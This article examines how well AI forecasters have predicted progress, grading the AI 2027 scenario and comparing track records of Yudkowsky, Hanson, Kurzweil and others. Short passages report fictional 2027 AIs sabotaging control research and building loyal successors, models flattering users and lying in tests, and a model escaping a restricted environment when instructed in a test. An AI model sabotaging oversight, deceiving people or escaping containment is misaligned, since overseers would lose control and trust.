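(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1.00) / 8 ≈ 53%

The authors preferred to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and since averaging this way made their forecast look less accurate, they can't have chosen it to look better. But they had not committed to a method when they published the scenario, and the one they chose gives dates closer to the longer timelines they had adopted by the time they chose it.

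The choice moves the dates considerably. In the story, the takeoff (the climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence) starts in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and ends in December 2027, after 32 months. Dividing both periods by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
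| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |

At 65%, the takeoff begins about seven months later than at 84%, from the same 15 results.

All these dates assume that the pace observed over nine months will hold for years. The authors doubt it will, because they expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. When they used a separate model to account for this, the predicted takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

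### The wrong graph and the wrong starting point

Two of the authors' earlier errors complicate the score. One was in a graph of coding time horizons that they shared alongside the scenario, which they say didn't correctly show what their model implied. The 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central curve from the model as it stood in April 2025.

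They reported both numbers and linked to a chart with both curves, so readers can choose. The case for 1.04 is that the model existed in April 2025 and the graph misrepresented it. The case for 0.66 is that readers saw the graph, and the authors had to pick the "central" curve after much of the outcome was known. A strict grader would use 0.66, because forecasters should be held to what they published. METR corrected its own horizons a few weeks after the grading, so neither number includes that correction.

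The other error was about how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, which the authors call uplift. After they published the scenario, METR released an experiment in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The authors lowered their uplift estimate for early 2025, so the uplift score was only 17%.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the authors predicted that AI would raise the speed of research from 1.2 to 1.5 times the human-only rate. They then learn that the speed actually started at 1.0 and has since risen to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, progress was 0.05 out of an expected 0.30, or 17%, but measured from the corrected one, it was 0.25 out of 0.30, or 83%.

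In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project post, one of the authors said that the scenario's grade on uplift was arguably unfairly harsh. The 17% figure is misleading as a measure of speed, but the mistake about the starting point still matters, because the scenario's takeoff begins when AI reaches a certain level of usefulness, and AI was further from that level than the authors had believed.

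These choices affect the overall result. If the overall score had been the average of five equally weighted categories (SWE-bench, time horizons, money, uplift and computing power), raising the uplift score from 17% to 83% would have added 13 percentage points, while lowering the time-horizon score from 1.04 to 0.66 would have subtracted almost eight.

Self-grading is also hardest to avoid for uplift. Anyone can look up a company's valuation, but the predicted and actual uplift figures are both the authors' own estimates. They had little evidence. Besides METR's experiment, they cite a survey in which the median member of Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding speed. They think this implies much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole, which also depends on enough computing power for experiments. One reader pointed out that individual Anthropic staff had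 reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

### The verdicts on the story

The authors also commented on the scenario's qualitative claims about 2025. They concluded that most were on pace, but they used no fixed scale and did not count hits and misses.

Several of the authors' grades seem plausible. AI 2027 describes companies advertising AI agents that can order food or work on a spreadsheet, but few people use them. That fits ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The scenario also has coding agents that work more like employees and save people hours. The authors rated this as fairly accurate, though people gave the agents fewer instructions through office chat programs than the scenario suggests. They also said they had overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which they had imagined as three to nine months and now put at two months at most.

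Some correct claims are weak evidence of forecasting skill. For example, AI 2027 describes how companies train AI models to follow a written list of principles, but its authors admit that this description was already true when they published it.

Other verdicts depend on interpretation. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample but don't mark the claim wrong, because a footnote in the original scenario excluded cases where users provoke the behaviour, and Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. Although the exclusion was written before the incident, an outside judge might well have marked the claim wrong.

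Readers of the AI Futures Project post challenged some of its verdicts. The post had rated the scenario's claims about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their models' risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter protection, and most studies measured how much AI helps beginners, which doesn't show that a beginner could build a weapon.

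Another reader asked how the claims about Agent-1, the fictional model at the centre of the late-2025 chapter, could be mostly correct. According to AI 2027's own graph, Agent-1 should be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person between a week and a month, and no real model came close to that in 2025. This is a serious problem for the qualitative grades, because every sentence of a description can fit a weaker system that lacks the ability the rest of the plot depends on.

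AI 2027 gave one reader the impression that the leading company would keep its best model to itself for months, but in early 2026 the public seemed to get new coding models about a month after the companies had them. One of the authors accepted this correction and said they had forgotten to mention it.

### The dispute with Second Thoughts

The blog Second Thoughts made the most pointed objection to the headline average of 65%. It argued that uplift matters most in the forecast, because the whole takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. If uplift was at only 17%, then the average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

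Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments. They explained the problem with the starting point, and Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly. (He also said 17% meant that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, but the rest of his explanation only makes sense if it was 17% *of* the predicted pace.) Kokotajlo said revenue had kept rising after the grading and was by then ahead of the scenario. He considers revenue quite direct evidence of what AI can do. Lifland thought valuation had caught up too, since the scenario has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026.

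The blog's author accepted the clarifications, added two corrections, and regretted not having contacted the forecasters first, but still disagreed with Kokotajlo about what AI companies' revenue shows. Kokotajlo compares the revenue with the scenario, while the blog's author compares it with benchmark results and concludes that sales are enormous for such a young technology but small for AI systems as capable as their test scores suggest.

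The blog post raised a more basic objection. Its author argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress would predict much the same events until AI becomes very powerful. If so, even a perfect score for 2025 would do little to show which group is right. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could separate the two views before then. He expects such evidence to exist, though it will need careful interpretation. The blog post's author softened the claim, saying the two views don't diverge *much*, and agreed that people should look for whatever evidence they can find.

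One commenter raised the same worry, arguing that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge break afterwards. In the commenter's view, getting the first right doesn't imply getting the second right.

Other critics focused on the calculations behind the scenario. Lifland told Filan that Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal had found real problems in the timelines model, and that the team had made changes as a result. He still rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

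### A higher score in August

The score has risen since February. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on August 16, said that reality seemed to be going about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, the simple method above would put the start of the takeoff between March and October 2027. The AI Futures Project blog had no newer timelines update in early October.

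These figures are averages since April 2025, so a rise from 65% to 80% (the middle of the August range) implies a much faster recent pace. At 65%, the world had covered nearly six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 80%, it had covered about 13 months of it in the 16 and a half months to mid-August 2026. It therefore covered a little over seven months of the scenario in the last seven and a half months, almost exactly the scenario's own speed. The low and high ends of the August range give recent paces of about 76% and 120% of that speed.

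But part of this increase may come from changes in the grading. For example, if the authors corrected the starting point for uplift in August, the average would rise even if nothing in the world had changed. Scores produced by different methods can't show acceleration, so the authors could help readers a lot by applying the February method to the August data.

Some of the next tests are fairly clear. In February the authors summarised the scenario as predicting that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. But when a reader of Second Thoughts asked about this, Lifland checked and found that the scenario showed a valuation of $3 trillion for December. The authors should say which figure counts before anyone grades the year.

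### Did the grading change the forecasts?

The authors describe the comparison as a way of forecasting to use alongside their other methods. They would look at how fast real events are unfolding compared with the scenario, then adjust their expectations to match.

There is only limited evidence that it has worked this way. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, before they had done the grading, and earlier in April 2026, two months after it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

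A new date of mid-2028 happens to match the adjusted result of the February grading, but FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the change to time horizons doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and to how well new coding agents were working in practice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped produce the original timelines forecast, and its estimates were the most conservative in the group.

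The pace score seems to have little influence on Lifland's views. In the scenario, AI that can replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after April 2025. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, about 62 months away. If events were following the scenario but more slowly, that median would imply a pace of 23/62, or about 37%. The observed pace was 65%, which would be a reason to move his forecast earlier. By January 2026 he had moved it later, to early 2032, even though the new forecast was for a slightly easier milestone. He may well have had good reasons, because most of his uncertainty is about how hard the last steps will be, and the pace in 2025 is weak evidence about that.

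The August update gives the clearest sign that the grading is being used. The AI Futures Project team combined three methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, and listed the new pace score among the factors behind their latest forecasts. The two main authors have access to the same grades and models, but they still disagree enough that a reader commenting on the update asked whether they were failing to persuade each other.

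### Misalignment and policy

The February grading barely covers the parts of *AI 2027* that matter most for deciding what to do. In the chapters about 2025, the AI flatters its users and sometimes lies in tests set up to provoke it, and researchers had already seen both behaviors. The alarming claims are about 2027, when AIs acquire goals that conflict with people's, appear to sabotage research meant to keep them under control, and build successors loyal to themselves. Those AIs are much more capable than any that existed at the time of the grading.

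A wrong detail in the scenario may be only weak evidence against the authors' views. Lifland recalls that they gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AI develops, because any specific guess is unlikely to be right. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. It is reasonable to treat a story this way, but testing the authors' view of misalignment then requires a separate list of claims that they would be surprised to see fail.

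In April 2026, FutureSearch informally compared the politics in AI 2027 with real events. In the story, the US Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The relationship then broke down over limits that Anthropic refused to drop, and in February 2026 the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked that decision. FutureSearch compared the dispute with a passage set in 2027 in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs.

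It also found technical parallels. In the scenario, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws. The company released the model to only about 40 organisations. When researchers told it to try to escape from a restricted environment, it got out and emailed one of them.

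Some of these matches are striking, and they moved FutureSearch's own forecast for superhuman coding from 2032 to 2031. Others are loose. In one, a government blacklisted a whole company, but the passage this supposedly matches has a company sidelining a few employees about a year later. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details of the story were right. It also names a large miss on China, which had played little visible part so far.

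A fair test would start with every political claim in the scenario, with its date, and count both failures and successes. Picking out events that resemble the story will make almost any detailed story look accurate, because the news contains so many events.

The authors don't claim that their grades settle whether a takeoff will begin in 2027. In February they wrote that it would probably be hard to be very confident about this even at the end of 2026. They have also begun giving policy advice. The AI Futures Project team published proposals for regulating American AI companies in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. If the world is moving at 80% of the pace of *AI 2027*, legislators have less time than most of them probably assume, but the 80% figure doesn't show whether the proposed rules would work.

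## Scoring individual forecasters of AI

*AI 2027* is a single document with dates and some numbers to check. Most people who give influential advice about AI have spread their predictions over years of essays, interviews and forum comments, so the forecaster or an outsider has to collect the predictions before anyone can score them. Alternatively, several forecasters can answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids searching through old texts.

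### Lists that forecasters publish themselves

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted accelerating technological progress since 1990, claims to be right 86% of the time. He counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support this claim, and found that 7% were correct. Luu reads predictions strictly and counts near misses as wrong, which explains some of the gap but surely not all of it.

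Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, publishes forecasts that are much easier to check. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks public forecasts about AI, describes one that she revised. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

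Twelve hours is only half of 24, but it was still February. If time horizons double every four months, they would reach about 68 hours in December, far above the range she had considered likely. She had also moved her forecasts towards faster progress once before. Two errors in the same direction suggest a bias, though two is a very small sample. The new forecast may be hard to resolve, because METR has few tasks that take a person more than eight hours.

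Other forecasters publish a list of predictions and wait to see which come true. *My AI Predictions for 2027* lists about twenty. Its author thought *AI 2027* was far too dramatic, and realised that he could not fairly gloat at the end of 2027 unless he had published his own predictions first. One is that the market for AI companions will at least double, which someone could check with sales figures. Another is that "nothing particularly scary happens", and a judge would have to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face counts. A third is that he will still believe AI improves his own productivity by less than 25%, which only he can resolve. He attached no probabilities, so nobody could measure his calibration even if every prediction were resolved correctly.

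A forecaster's self-published list of predictions is more credible when the forecaster grades it harshly. Luu judged about half of the programmer Steve Yegge's old predictions correct, and Yegge gave himself a lower score. Luu found harsh self-grading common among people who predicted well, but he picked those people from memory and may have remembered the ones who fit the pattern.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

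In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI. The researcher Ben Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this because of who had said it. His reply, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, is the best-known attempt to use an AI strategist's track record against him. The argument has five steps:

1. People who are new to AI risk reasonably take some of their views from those who have studied it for longer.
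2. They should give a person's estimates more or less weight depending on how reliable that person's past predictions were.
3. Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic predictions about technology with too much confidence.
4. He does not seem to have publicly taken these errors into account.
5. His estimate of the risk therefore deserves no more weight than that of any other capable person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

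Most of the post supports the third step, with these examples:

| Period | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1999 | Powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | His small team would build AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could build an AI that suddenly outgrew the rest of the world | Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data |
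| Early 2010s | The chance of doom from AI was around 50% | The arguments had large gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice give strong reasons to fear advanced AI | Rohin Shah and others showed that they imply little about how AI will behave |

The first two are failed predictions with dates, but Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first. The third has not strictly resolved, since nobody has yet built an AI of the kind he described. The last two are really opinions about how strong an argument was, not predictions, and someone who rejects Garfinkel's criticism of the argument has no reason to count them as errors.

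To support the fourth step, Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but mainly because it neglected the difficulty of alignment. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not asked why he had been so confident about dates and methods. Garfinkel contrasts him with Holden Karnofsky, who was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk, then changed his mind and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

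### Selection, and the price of original ideas

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and expected a fuller review to be more favourable. He admitted he had not properly read two of the technical papers he criticised, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post.

He later explained how he had chosen the post's examples. While reading old mailing lists and papers, he had formed the impression that some dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He wrote down the first cases that came to mind, then realised that defending the general claim would take a thorough review, which he did not want to spend time on. He now thought he should have explained this in the post. He also thought he might drop the example about rational choice, and that he had not supported his conclusion about deference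 well enough.

Critics also objected that a similar list could discredit almost anyone who has written a lot, and one commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He also thought the old belief was unusually relevant because it is so similar to the present one.

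The other came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that those with clean records have often just avoided big claims. In his view, if readers reward a lack of visible errors, they will end up following cautious people who mostly repeat each other. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been early because they were overconfident, and may have since become attached to it.

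Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He wanted readers to correct for this and then still give Yudkowsky's outlook substantial weight. As an example, he took an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, and supposed that Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely while everyone else thinks it 10% likely. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets

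0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice the 10% a reader would get by ignoring him. Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely decide a grant in such an uncertain field.

Another commenter thought the differences were often far larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. A funder choosing between AI and biosecurity therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

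The two calculations differ mainly because Ngo corrects for overconfidence first. But he chose the factor of two for illustration. One could estimate the actual factor from a record of past probabilities and outcomes. Most of Garfinkel's examples have no probability attached, so they give a reader some reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence but can't show by how much.

### One debate, two winners

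A reviewer can reduce cherry-picking by scoring a whole document. The obvious candidate is the argument that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began in 2008. MIRI published it as a book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself and get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs and firms to improve together, trading with and copying from each other.

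*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, goes through the book looking for claims that later events had tested. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether a person who had believed Yudkowsky or a person who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened. Hanson came out slightly ahead. Readers of the LessWrong copy looked at the same claims and often disagreed:

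| Issue | Reviewer's verdict | What some readers argued |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky was right that it is not | Hanson's praise for Cyc shows that he would not have expected modern AI to work at all |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little | – |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson: yes | Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain models instead of reusing them |
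| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson: yes | The reviewer misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson: no | With today's algorithms, people in 2008 could have got far on their own hardware |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Unclear | Hanson, because the best systems lean heavily on human writing |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | The idea behind modern language models is very simple |

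The disagreement over sharing shows how this happens. The reviewer noted that developers routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, and can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers. A reader replied that averaging requires both networks to have started from the same training, which rules it out for most large models. Another doubted that if one model had learned fact X and a second had learned fact Y, anyone could easily give both facts to each. All of these claims could be true, and because Hanson and Yudkowsky never specified how easy sharing would have to be, each side can choose the examples that suit it.

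Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996. Nobody has built such a mind, though in principle someone still could. One reader defended him by pointing out that people can now run good language models on a laptop. The reviewer answered that these models were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning, which is a large part of intelligence.

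A forecaster's memory of past arguments can also be hard to verify. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing to Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it, and cited the broad abilities of modern language models as support. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but it can't count as part of this record unless someone finds the text.

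Even Hanson's current view of the risk is disputed. The reviewer reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%. A reader recalled that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at around 30%. Hanson, unlike Yudkowsky, may not regard a future in which AIs replace people as doom.

A LessWrong user who later reviewed the post compared some predictors to astrologers, who are good at writing things that people later read as having come true. If informed people still can't agree on the result after the deadline, the original claim may not have been much of a prediction. This seems right, and applies to Hanson as much as to Yudkowsky. The reviewer advises ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

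### Three science fiction writers

People often told Karnofsky not to take forecasts of powerful AI seriously because nobody can predict the distant future. In response, he looked for past thinkers whose predictions were old enough to grade but who were not famous for having been right. He searched for science fiction's "Big Three", settled on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the research group Arb Research to score their predictions. He describes the result in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022).

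In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files covering roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. It left out their fiction because a novelist may describe a future without expecting it. Arb found hundreds of predictions through text searches and manual reading, and contractors marked each one as right, wrong, or in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. They also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for something no existing trend suggested. Arb offered readers $5 for every entry they persuaded it to correct.

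Karnofsky looked only at predictions made at least 30 years ahead and found that Asimov was right about half the time, often on difficult points. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his correct predictions were trivial, such as that nobody would invent time travel. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, written for Arb, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either".

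Karnofsky argued that if these men's casual guesses came true half the time, careful forecasts deserve to be taken seriously. The men had mostly guessed without much effort, whereas researchers at Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to lead, had spent thousands of hours forecasting transformative AI. His argument supported his own organisation's work, which is a reason to check the scoring closely.

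Luu did so and objected to several parts of it. Karnofsky had left out every prediction that Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss, while Luu would count near misses as wrong. If a writer made 100 predictions, with 40 right, 40 wrong and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method would give 40 out of 80, or 50%, and Luu's would give 40 out of 100, or 40%.

Luu also rejected some of the predictions Arb had marked as clearly right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Another was that computers "may well" help people to be creative, which would not have been false even if computers had never done so. He thought Karnofsky was wrong to compare the success rate of such loose claims with that of precise modern forecasts. Even with stricter marking, Luu found that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists he had scored himself.

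Luu took those futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Apart from Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. He thought they did badly because they applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the subjects they were predicting, and did not study their errors. None of the names on the list had a good record, so he had to choose the accurate predictors himself, which he acknowledges weakens the comparison.

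### Four success rates from one set of grades

In an earlier project, volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu criticised Karnofsky for taking the results to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. The 12% was the share of all grades that were "true", and because volunteers could skip any predictions they wanted, it did not measure the share of predictions that were true.

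*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, recounts the same data after removing nine volunteers who had skipped a lot. The answer depends on the rule for calling a prediction true:

| Rule | True predictions | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median grade is 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Average grade below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common grade is 1 | 14 | 13% |

Luu had used the first rule, which the writer of the reply thought gave too much weight to a few people who had misread a prediction or got their facts wrong. On a prediction about cochlear implants, for example, the most common grade was 1, but many volunteers gave a 4 or 5, probably because they had different ideas of what "widely used" meant. Kurzweil does poorly under all four rules, so the choice of rule matters less for judging him than for judging anyone who quotes a single percentage.

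Luu also made an error. He criticised Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive because he thought a sixfold increase in computing power raised her probability from 34% to 52%. A commenter, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, explained that the increase was closer to 900-fold, which makes the change quite reasonable. Luu corrected his post. He had repeated a figure from another critic without understanding where it came from, although he had accused others of not checking what they cite.

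None of this tests Karnofsky's main claim. Open Philanthropy's researchers worked harder than Asimov did and stated probabilities, but most of their forecasts cover decades and have not resolved. Luu replied that adding a probability at the end of a weak analysis does not improve it, which is true in general, but he did not show that Open Philanthropy's analyses were weak enough for this to matter.

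### Is the AI Prophecy Index reliable?

Scoring by hand is slow. In January 2025, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* proposed automating much of Arb's method with language models, and asked what would make readers trust the results. The AI Prophecy Index, a similar project, lists 56 predictions by three people: 22 by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher; 22 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm; and 12 by Cotra. An AI helps write the assessments, and the site has a notice advising readers to check the linked sources before relying on the assessments.

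Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The index marks this as right by counting the combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, about $270 billion a year. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing. The index also adds up several companies, though the prediction can be read as applying to each one separately. This evidence therefore doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was right, though he may have been.

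Some entries in the index are not predictions. For example, Cotra said that no major AI company had committed a fixed share of its computing power or staff time to alignment for the period when AI begins to automate research. This described the situation at the time, and the index marks it as correct because the situation has not changed. The index also contains factual errors. Its entry on the Mathematical Olympiad implies that an AI had to solve all six problems to win gold in 2025, but a gold medal does not require that.

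The largest problem with the index is that its hit rates count only predictions it has already marked right or wrong. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2027 can come true early, but it can't fail until the deadline has passed. In the spring of 2026, the index had scored five of the 19 predictions listed under 2026 and 2027, all of them as right. Aschenbrenner's prediction that total AI investment would reach $1 trillion by 2027 was already a success. His prediction of AI that can fully replace human researchers by about 2027 was still open, although according to the index most experts now expected it later.

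If someone makes ten predictions for 2027 and five will come true, two of them early, a reader who checks in 2026 will see a hit rate of two out of two instead of the eventual five out of ten. Scorers can avoid this by scoring each prediction only at its deadline, even if it comes true early. Until the deadlines pass, the index is convenient for finding claims and sources, but its hit rates should not count for or against anyone.

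### When everyone answers the same question

The simplest way to avoid disputes over old texts is for two people to agree on a question beforehand. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes how by 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected a gradual takeoff, had replaced Hanson as Yudkowsky's main opponent on how suddenly AI would take off. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length but had trouble finding near-term events they disagreed about.

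They did find one. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the Brier scores for this question are

Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85

Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71

Yudkowsky did better, though both men had thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold. He had given that result twice the probability his opponent did, so a reader who began with even odds on whose view of AI progress was the better guide should now favour his by two to one, or about 67%. The opposite result would have been much weaker evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 0.84 to 0.92, and the same reader's confidence in Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%.

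The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament thought the same achievement even less likely, so both bettors beat them on this question. Unlike with the 700-page debate, nobody has to argue about who was closer. But the bet is only indirectly about the takeoff. A gradualist can accept that AI became good at mathematics sooner than expected and still think the effects on the economy will build up over years, so they should change their view by less than the two-to-one ratio implies.

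Larger sets of shared questions allow more comparisons. AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, surveyed people on what would happen in 2025. Respondents forecast a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI revenues by about half. Someone who expected fast progress in general would have done well on revenue and badly on the benchmark, so the respondents' ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the survey asked.

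The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is better for comparing people, because participants could not raise their scores by choosing easy subjects. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild predictions. Although this takes some skill, his score is weak evidence of how he would do on questions he did not choose.

People who forecast accurately on shared questions do seem to stay accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which uses data from forecasting competitions, found that psychological tests help predict who will do well when little is known about a forecaster's record, but past accuracy becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. It also found that estimates of skill improve when they account for how far ahead each person forecast, because forecasting a day ahead is easier than forecasting a year ahead. To find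 the best forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of people and asking a hundred or so questions. No group of well-known AI strategists has answered close to that many questions.

### From benchmark scores to strategy

Nobody has shown that people who predict AI benchmarks well also give better strategic advice. Research on forecasters has tested whether accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others. To test whether it also predicts better advice, researchers would need a measure of how good each person's advice was, and none exists.

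Forecasting accuracy should have some connection to the quality of strategic advice. A strategist who repeatedly underestimates AI will recommend preparations that come too late. Cotra's forecasts rose more than fourfold in two months, and anyone who had planned around the January figure had good reason to reconsider. Luu found that good predictors had detailed knowledge and an interest in their own errors, qualities that should also help people choose between plans.

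But some habits that improve a forecaster's score would make them a worse strategist. A person who always bets against dramatic change will usually win, but will miss the rare disaster that matters most. Ngo's point about originality also applies, because someone has to notice a danger before anyone can put a probability on it, and none of the scores in this section measures that.

The closest thing to a test is Luu's account of Microsoft in the 1990s. Its executives understood the technology in detail and predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu thinks this helped the company outlast rivals that had planned badly. Microsoft still failed to control the internet, although its executives had foreseen how that might happen.

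## Whether admitting mistakes informs readers or mainly earns trust

Harsh self-grading makes a forecaster more believable, and a mistakes page can do the same for an organisation. This may be because readers learn what went wrong, how the organisation noticed, and what it did next. Or they may mostly learn that the organisation admits mistakes, and then trust its other claims more than they should.

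A mistakes page can both inform readers and earn their trust. GiveWell's page describes how its founders promoted GiveWell without saying they worked there, which donors would want to know before giving. The admission also makes GiveWell look candid, so readers may place more trust in its estimates of deaths averted, even though the episode has nothing to do with them.

A mistakes page that informs readers should raise their trust in organisations that deserve it and lower their trust in those that don't, whereas one that only earns trust will raise it in both.

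### What a page costs a careless organisation

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an act can reveal quality even if it achieves nothing else. Suppose employers would pay 2 to a worker they knew was productive and 1 to anyone else, but can't tell which workers are productive. A unit of schooling costs an unproductive worker 1 in effort and money, but a productive worker only 0.5.

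If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker benefits from getting the schooling, which costs them 0.75 and leaves them with 1.25. An unproductive worker does better without it, because it would cost them 1.5 and leave them with 0.5. Schooling therefore sorts the workers even if it teaches them nothing. It is a costly signal, an act that shows quality because it would cost a worse worker or organisation more. If schooling cost everyone the same, employers couldn't use it to tell workers apart.

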